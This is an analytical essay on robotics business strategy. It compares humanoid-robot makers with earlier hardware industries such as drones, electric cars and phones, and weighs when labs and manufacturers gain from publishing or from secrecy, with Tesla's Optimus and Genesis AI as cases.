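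Knuhtsen and colleagues credit the Blade battery with much of BYD's later growth. The battery's long, thin cells waste less space in the pack, so a cheap but bulky chemistry could give family cars enough range. BYD's sales of electric and plug-in cars then grew 3.2 times, from 189,000 in 2020 to about 600,000 in 2021. But total Chinese sales of such cars grew about 2.6 times that year, so BYD's share rose only from roughly 14% to 17%.

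The battery industry weakens the case for making key parts in-house. CATL, which makes batteries but no cars, sells about twice as many batteries as BYD. When Tesla adopted the cheap battery chemistry that BYD uses for its own Model 3, it bought the cells from CATL. Tesla does much of its own work on Optimus, but it became the world's most valuable carmaker while buying most of its car batteries, the most expensive part of the car, from other companies.

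Tesla's first car, released in 2008, was a sports car that cost about $100,000. The company used the money and reputation from its expensive cars to develop cheaper ones. BYD started with cheap cars and improved them. Both companies became very large, so robot makers have a precedent for starting with either expensive or cheap products.

### Phones, where open and closed designs both lasted

Nokia sold more than 400 million phones in 2007, about 40% of the world total. It owned large factories, ran one of the best supply chains in any industry and developed its own software. Apple introduced the iPhone the same year and sold fewer than four million. By 2014, Nokia had sold its phone business to Microsoft.

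Manufacturing capacity didn't save Nokia once customers began to choose phones for their software. Nokia and BlackBerry both designed their phones and software together, but that integration didn't save them either. Apple also designs its phones and operating system together, and now the main chip, but it pays companies such as Foxconn to assemble its phones. iRobot outsourced assembly too, but Apple buys on such a scale that its suppliers build production lines to its specifications.

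Google let any phone maker use Android for free. Android now runs on about seven in ten smartphones, but Apple usually takes well over half of the industry's profit. Samsung sold the most phones for most of the 2010s but depended on software that Google controlled. The industry therefore had different winners in software share, profit and phone sales. HTC, which made the first Android phone, fared badly because any competitor could use the same software.

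Healy sees robotics beginning to divide in the same way, between open platforms for developers and closed systems in which one company controls the hardware, software and models. Such a split can last for many years, as it has in phones. But Android spread because phones are so alike that an app written for one touchscreen works on another with little change. Robots' bodies differ much more, and even a small difference can make a robot drop what it is holding, so it will be harder for an open model to become the standard.

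### What the comparisons leave out

The lesson from earlier hardware industries depends on which example is chosen. DJI and BYD suggest that manufacturing is decisive, while Nokia suggests that it is almost useless. Apple can be used to argue for either integration or outsourcing manufacturing. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose two Chinese companies that won, but a fuller list of large, low-cost Chinese producers would include the solar firms that lost billions.

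Which companies count as winners also depends on when someone asks. iRobot was worth $3.56 billion in 2021, nineteen years after the first Roomba, and Unimation was still one of the leading robot makers two decades after its first sale. A founder or early investor might well have called either company a winner.

The biggest difference between these earlier products and general-purpose robots is what the software has to do. A drone has a pilot, a car has a driver and a phone has an owner who decides what to do with it. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair can turn round and carry on. Companies could sell these products, and then compete on cost and quality, long before anyone had built a machine that could handle unfamiliar work by itself. Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that DJI and BYD opened up their markets once the product worked, and that Unitree's first humanoids were not very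 capable. Driverless cars are a closer match because their software was the hard part, and in that industry the company with far fewer cars got ahead.

Knuhtsen and colleagues treat the actuator as Unitree's version of DJI's flight controller, since each was the most expensive and difficult part of its product. But the flight controller was valuable mainly because it let an ordinary person fly, and much of it was software. Its hardware hardly changed when Wang's team at DJI moved from helicopters to drones. Fanuc and BYD also made the part that limited what their products could do, controls for Fanuc and battery cells for BYD, although Tesla shows that a company can sometimes buy such a part. If robots are held back mainly by weak joints, Unitree has chosen the right part to own, but if the main problem is the AI, the model is the closest equivalent to the flight controller, and DJI's history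 is as encouraging for Physical Intelligence as for Unitree.

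## What each account implies about secrecy

DJI and Fanuc did well while keeping most of their software closed, but they already had working products. Most makers of general-purpose robots don't, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6* argues that this makes secrecy a mistake for the smaller ones. Labs that depend on venture capital may run out of money before anyone builds a useful general-purpose robot. If today's leader probably won't be the eventual winner, a small technical lead is also hardly worth protecting. The newsletter therefore recommends that labs publish more, including failed experiments, bottlenecks and business problems, so that the field reaches a working product sooner.

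The author makes an exception for companies that expect manufacturing capacity to decide the winners, since they have a reason to be secretive. Tesla's "share nothing" approach makes sense to that extent.

### When publishing pays

The argument for small labs comes down to a trade between the size of a lab's share and the chance that there will be anything to share:

expected gain = chance that the field succeeds in time × lab's share × value of the market

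The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade, with a market worth 100.

| Situation | Chance of success | Lab's share | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from success, secret | 30% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Far from success, open | 36% | 18% | 6.5 |
| Near success, secret | 80% | 20% | 16.0 |
| Near success, open | 82% | 18% | 14.8 |

Openness reduces the lab's share by a tenth in both cases. It is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than a ninth, from 30% to above 33.3%, or from 80% to above 88.9%. If the chance were already 90% or more, openness could not leave the lab better off.

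A lab may lose much less than a tenth of its share by publishing early. Rivals matched Physical Intelligence's first models in roughly nine months to a little over a year, so if the market is still several years away, a method that a lab keeps secret today will probably lose most of its value before then.

The bigger problem is that labs that don't publish benefit too. Suppose five labs have equal shares, and each one that publishes raises the field's chance of success by only two percentage points. A lab that publishes still loses a tenth of its share, which the other four divide among themselves.

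| Labs that publish | Gain for each open lab | Gain for each silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0 |
| One | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Four | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| All five | 8.0 | – |

Every lab does better if all five publish than if none does, but each does better still if it withholds its own work while the others publish. The newsletter's argument is therefore stronger as advice to the group than to any single lab. A lab gains from publishing only if many others build on its work, as they do on Physical Intelligence's, or if publishing brings it some private benefit.

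The newsletter suggests that Physical Intelligence publishes because it expects the benefits, attracting researchers and speeding up the industry, to outweigh the harm. The author expects the company to become more secretive as it nears a commercial product or a major breakthrough, as OpenAI did when its models improved. This may already be happening. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0 and π0.5 but not those of its later models, and it now offers other companies a trial service instead, though it still publishes detailed papers.

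### Researchers who want to publish

The clearest private benefit of letting scientists publish is cheaper recruitment. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers. It compared the offers each person received, because good scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide the trade-off between the two. Companies that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less pay on average.

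If robotics researchers accept a quarter less pay in return for being allowed to publish, as Stern's study of biologists suggests, a lab that forbids publication would have to pay a third more for the same people. For example, a hypothetical lab with $1 billion that spends $20 million a month, including $8 million on researchers who accept the lower pay, has enough money for 50 months. If it banned publication, those researchers would need $10.7 million a month, and the money would last about 44 months. The effect in robotics may differ, because researchers there may care more about shares in a fast-growing company than about publishing.

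*The Price of Silence*, a study of what scientists would want in return for giving up publication, found that more able and better-trained scientists required a larger pay increase. Those who valued publications mainly as a way to get their next job would accept a smaller one, presumably because money can replace a career benefit more easily than it can replace the other rewards of publishing.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* also describes publishing as a possible "ticket of admission" that gives a company earlier access to outside discoveries. A robotics lab whose researchers give talks and review papers may hear about a useful method months before it is published. This benefit could raise pay rather than lower it, because scientists who bring in valuable knowledge can ask for a share of what it earns. The 25% is therefore the net result of two effects, and the value of publishing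 to a company could be larger.

Tesla can offer researchers things that a small lab can't, such as a factory to work in and a chance to see a design built in huge numbers. It may lose some researchers by publishing little, but this probably hurts it less than it would hurt a start-up whose main attraction is its research.

### Whether a factory makes secrecy unnecessary

There is a good argument that a company betting on manufacturing need not be secretive, although the newsletter assumes it should be. If competitors lack the factories to use an idea, publishing it gives them very little.

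In *Profiting from technological innovation*, the economist Teece (1986) tried to explain why inventors often earn little from their inventions. When an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution and service. One of Teece's examples was EMI, the British music and electronics company that introduced the CT scanner. Within a few years, EMI lost its lead to American companies, including General Electric, which already knew how to sell complicated machines to hospitals and keep them running.

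If manufacturing decides the winners, a company with the only factory that can make a million robots a year could publish its robot model without losing its advantage. A small lab could improve the model but would still need someone to build the robots. A company making 100,000 robots a year could also publish a design change that saves $500 per robot. It would save $50 million a year, while a rival making 2,000 robots would save $1 million.

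But if the rival also makes 100,000, both save $50 million, and competition soon forces them to pass most of that on to customers. A factory therefore protects its owner only from companies without a comparable one. Tesla's strongest competitors include Unitree, AgiBot and Xiaomi, all of which can manufacture. Publishing a good idea would be fairly safe for Tesla if only model labs read it, but it is dangerous because these manufacturers read it too.

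The factory also has to suit the design that the industry settles on. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, another statement of Teece's theory, adds the idea of a dominant design, the basic form that most makers of a product eventually adopt. An expensive specialized factory built before then may turn out to be set up for the wrong product. Humanoid makers have not yet agreed on gears, hands or even legs, and Tesla is still struggling with the Optimus hand. Its Fremont line is a large investment that might become a scarce asset, so Tesla has a weaker reason to publish than if the line already were one.

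A manufacturer might therefore have more reason to be open later, whereas a lab has most reason to be open at the start, when everyone might fail. A company like Tesla has more reason to be secretive until its factory works, and could be more open once it can build far more robots than anyone else.

### Why factories keep their methods secret

Even a company that can safely publish its model should probably keep secret how it makes its robots. The best evidence is a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing, described in Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh's *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). The laboratories reported the share of their inventions for which each method of protection had worked.

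| Method of protection | New products | New manufacturing processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Own manufacturing capability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The survey shows that companies have fewer good alternatives to secrecy for protecting factory methods than for protecting products. Secrecy worked equally often for both, so the survey doesn't show that factory methods are easier to hide. Being first worked about as often as secrecy for products but much less often for processes, and patents came last for both. A patent on a way of hardening gears gives competitors a method to try, and the owner can hardly inspect their factories to see whether they are using it.

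According to notes on Teece's paper at edegan.com, secrecy can work when buyers can't discover the technology by examining the product. This is more likely when the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can pass it on only by demonstrating it. Much of what workers learn in a robot factory is tacit. For example, an experienced worker may know from the feel of a gearbox that a bearing has gone in slightly crooked, and a buyer can't learn that skill by measuring the robot's gears.

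Tacit knowledge also makes strict secrecy less important, because a company could publish its assembly manual and still be hard to copy. The greater danger is that experienced people leave. *Secrecy and Patents* studied a law that American states adopted to strengthen trade-secret protection. Companies filed about 39% fewer patents one year after a state adopted it, with smaller effects later, which suggests that they treat secrecy and patents as substitutes. The effect was larger where companies had less power to stop employees from joining competitors. Tesla has less of this power over its Optimus team in California, so trade-secret law matters a great deal to it.

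Tesla has nevertheless applied for patents on its robot hand. That fits the survey quite well, since competitors will be able to take the hand apart once Tesla sells it but will never see most of the production line.

### What each kind of company would hide

Most companies can publish some of their work and keep the rest secret. *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (Joachim Henkel, 2006) is a survey of companies that adapted the Linux operating system for use inside machines. Many voluntarily released much of the code they had written but held back the parts that set their products apart. Small companies had particular reason to release code, because other developers would help improve it. Robotics companies can also publish selectively, and what they should hold back depends on what they think will decide the winners.

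A company that bets on research has most reason to hide the method that lets its model learn more from each hour of data. It can safely publish results, and it can release a model once it has a better one. Generalist makes the same bet as Physical Intelligence but publishes only blog posts. Both policies can make sense if the companies disagree about how close they are to success, or if Generalist thinks its half a million hours of recordings already give it a lead worth protecting.

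A company that bets on manufacturing would keep its test procedures, rejection rates and supplier prices secret. But it has good reason to boast about output, because customers and suppliers prefer a company that seems likely to last. In November 2025, UBTech released a video showing ranks of its Walker S2 humanoids ready for delivery. Shenzhen Government Online (2025) reported that the head of an American robotics company called the video fake, and that UBTech attributed such doubts to a poor understanding of Chinese manufacturing. The video was good publicity and gave competitors almost no help in building a robot.

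Such a company may even gain by giving away its robot model. Customers need both a body and a model, so a free model leaves them more money to spend on the body, and more of them will want one. Every maker whose robots can run the model shares the gain. A company that sells a quarter of the robots might expect about a quarter of the extra sales, which could still be worth more than it would have earned from selling a mediocre model.

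If hardware integration decides the winners, a company has less reason to keep its model weights secret. Competitors can't do much with a model that works well only on the body its makers designed for it. An integrated firm that fears they could is implicitly accepting that models transfer fairly well between bodies. It would have more reason to hide the details that connect the model to the body, such as how the software corrects for friction in a tendon.

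An integrated firm can still show its robot's body. Before delivering NEO to homes, 1X published videos of the robot's new hand, which has 25 joints and a tendon system that 1X developed itself, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. 1X is as integrated as Tesla and faces the same competitors, so integration alone doesn't explain why Tesla shows less.

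A company that bets on its choice of market would hide which jobs make money, what customers pay and what usually goes wrong at their sites. A small market may have room for only one supplier, so a company that announces its profits there could lose the market to a competitor. But this company has more reason than the others to publish its failure rate. A laundry choosing between two robots wants to know how often each one stops, and a good record would bring in customers faster than another video of a robot folding clothes.

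York Yang's essay on ten months of running Dyna's robots is an example of this kind of selective disclosure. It shares a general lesson about deployment and advertises that Dyna has learned it, but doesn't reveal to competitors how long an installation takes or how much Dyna earns from one.

### What the largest manufacturers do

If the newsletter's exception is right, companies with large factories should publish little. But the two largest humanoid makers, AgiBot and Unitree, have both released models, recordings and code. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars on a far larger scale, publishes detailed papers about its robot models.

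This is good evidence that a company can bet on manufacturing without hiding its research. It is weaker evidence that openness helps, since both companies sold robots successfully for reasons that have little to do with their models. The companies may also be publishing where they have the least to lose. Unitree leads in cheap actuators but trails in AI, so releasing a model such as WLA-1.0 may attract outside developers without giving the best labs anything they lack. Unitree has not released comparable details of how it cuts its gears.

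AgiBot doesn't quite fit even that pattern. It released the drawings of its small X1 humanoid and licensed its manufacturing technology to Minth in Serbia for $4 million. That would be a very low price if AgiBot thought factory knowledge would decide which companies win. Perhaps it expects its designs to change so fast that today's knowledge will soon be worthless, or it may value a European factory more than keeping that knowledge secret.

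Tesla therefore can't justify sharing nothing just by pointing to its factories. But unlike AgiBot and Unitree, it doesn't yet sell its robots, so it can still keep their hardware secret. Competitors can buy AgiBot's and Unitree's robots and take them apart, whatever those companies publish.

### Tesla's own explanation

In April 2026, when investors asked when Tesla would unveil the third version of Optimus, Elon Musk gave a reason for keeping it hidden. He said that rival companies study each new Tesla video one frame at a time and imitate as much of the robot as possible, so he saw some value in not showing new technology until it was close to production, according to the transcript of Tesla's earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He also said that the robot already worked but that parts of its appearance needed finishing.

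Competitors could plausibly copy from video, since a good engineer can count a robot's joints, estimate how fast they move and see where the motors are. Electrek reported that Tesla had originally planned to show its robot in the first quarter of 2026. In October, Tesla announced that production had begun on its high-volume line. Waiting until then to show the robot would have denied competitors at least six months of study, which is a long time for a company that can test a new actuator every few weeks.

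Musk may also believe that Tesla has more to lose than anyone else. In April 2025 he said he didn't think any company in any country could match Tesla in humanoids, but he worried that Chinese companies would rank second through tenth (Lim, 2025, *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world’s top 10*). A company that thinks it is ahead of many fast manufacturers has no reason to follow the newsletter's advice, which is based on the assumption that the current leader will probably lose.

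Some of Musk's other statements weaken his explanation. CFi.CN's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) reported that he told the latest shareholder meeting that making the robot at scale was at least ten times as hard as designing it. In July he had called Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up and said it had no existing supply chain, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. If production is that much harder than design, a competitor who copies the design from a video has done less than a tenth of the work.

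Tesla also hasn't kept to its own condition for the unveiling. By early December, the high-volume line had been running for weeks, but the robot was eight months late and Musk still gave no date for showing it. His condition might have meant production in large numbers, which he doesn't expect until late 2027. Pictures of what seemed to be the new version had already appeared in September, as Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) describes.

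Musk's explanation covers only the robot's design. It doesn't explain why Tesla publishes neither papers on the AI that controls the robot nor figures for how many robots the company has built.

### When silence hides weakness

A company may keep quiet because its results are poor. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers can infer this from its silence. Suppose five companies make robots that run for 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 hours between failures, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, at 300 hours, the best two will publish. The average of the other three is 200, so buyers now expect 200 hours from any company that stays silent, and the company with 300 has a reason to publish too. The company with 200 then does the same, which leaves only the worst one silent.

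Almost no robotics company publishes failure rates. Buyers have no standard test to check them against, and a robot that runs for 500 hours without failing while moving empty boxes might manage only 50 in a kitchen. Because so few companies publish these rates, the lack of one from Tesla is only weak evidence that its robots are unreliable.

Tesla's silence about output is more suspicious, because Unitree and AgiBot announce how many humanoids they have built. Musk was asked on the January 2026 earnings call how many Optimus robots Tesla had and didn't answer, Electrek reported. Tesla then dropped references to mass production from its second-quarter presentation. Musk's latest forecast, in December, didn't give a number of robots either, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026).

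Disappointing output is a better explanation than fear of copying for why Tesla hides how many robots it has made, because a competitor can't use that number to build a better hand. Tesla missed its 2025 target entirely. In August 2026, before it announced the start of production on the high-volume line, it was reportedly building several hundred robots a week, which was few compared with its goal of 20,000. A public company may also avoid interim figures because investors react badly to them, even when its engineers are satisfied.

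Tesla's demonstrations have sometimes made its robot look more capable than it was. People remotely controlled the Optimus robots that served beer at a 2024 event, and Tesla has sped up some of its videos, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Stock Falls After Elon Musk Frets Over the Difficulty of Building*. In July 2026 Musk dismissed competitors' impressive demonstrations as preprogrammed or remotely controlled. Buyers have little reason to take videos from Tesla or its competitors at face value, so a company with a truly autonomous robot could gain a lot by letting outsiders test it.

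Each explanation is probably right about some of what Tesla withholds. Tesla has good reason to hide its production methods, and some reason to hide a new hand for a few months. Weak results are a more convincing explanation for the missing robot counts. The newsletter's more innocent explanation, that small labs may have no time to write up their work, can't apply to a company of Tesla's size.

### The hand in Genesis AI's video

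Secrecy can also make people distrust a company whose work they would otherwise have admired. In May 2026, Genesis AI released a video of a robot that cooked a meal, solved a Rubik's cube and played the piano. Its press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), described a "proprietary" robotic hand the size of a human one and quoted a co-founder on the advantages of "controlling every layer". The Robot Report repeated the chief executive's statement that the company's robotic brain and hand were the most advanced in the industry.

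But the hands in the video came from a Chinese manufacturer. Genesis AI's longer blog post, *GENE-26.5* (2026), said that the model "currently runs on" an existing hardware platform, which it did not name, and that the company's own Genesis Hand 1.0 was the next step. A careful reader could work out that these were different hands, but many commenters hadn't and felt misled.

Genesis AI was not an especially secretive company. It had earlier released its physics simulator for anyone to use, according to Machine Heart's *Genesis AI Shows Embodied Model That Cooks, Experiments and Plays Piano*. In the blog post, the company admitted that a separate program had worked out how to solve the cube and that the piano player was a separately trained model. It also reported that its own control software had cut the arms' average tracking error from about 20 mm to 2 mm. These details helped readers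 judge the demonstration, though some doubted it because of the one detail that was missing.

The newsletter's author still considers the result a breakthrough but blames the messaging for an avoidable loss of trust. Using bought hands arguably made the result more useful, because it suggested the model didn't depend on a body Genesis AI had designed for it. Omitting the supplier's name from the announcement protected very little, since anyone who knew the hand could recognize it in the video.
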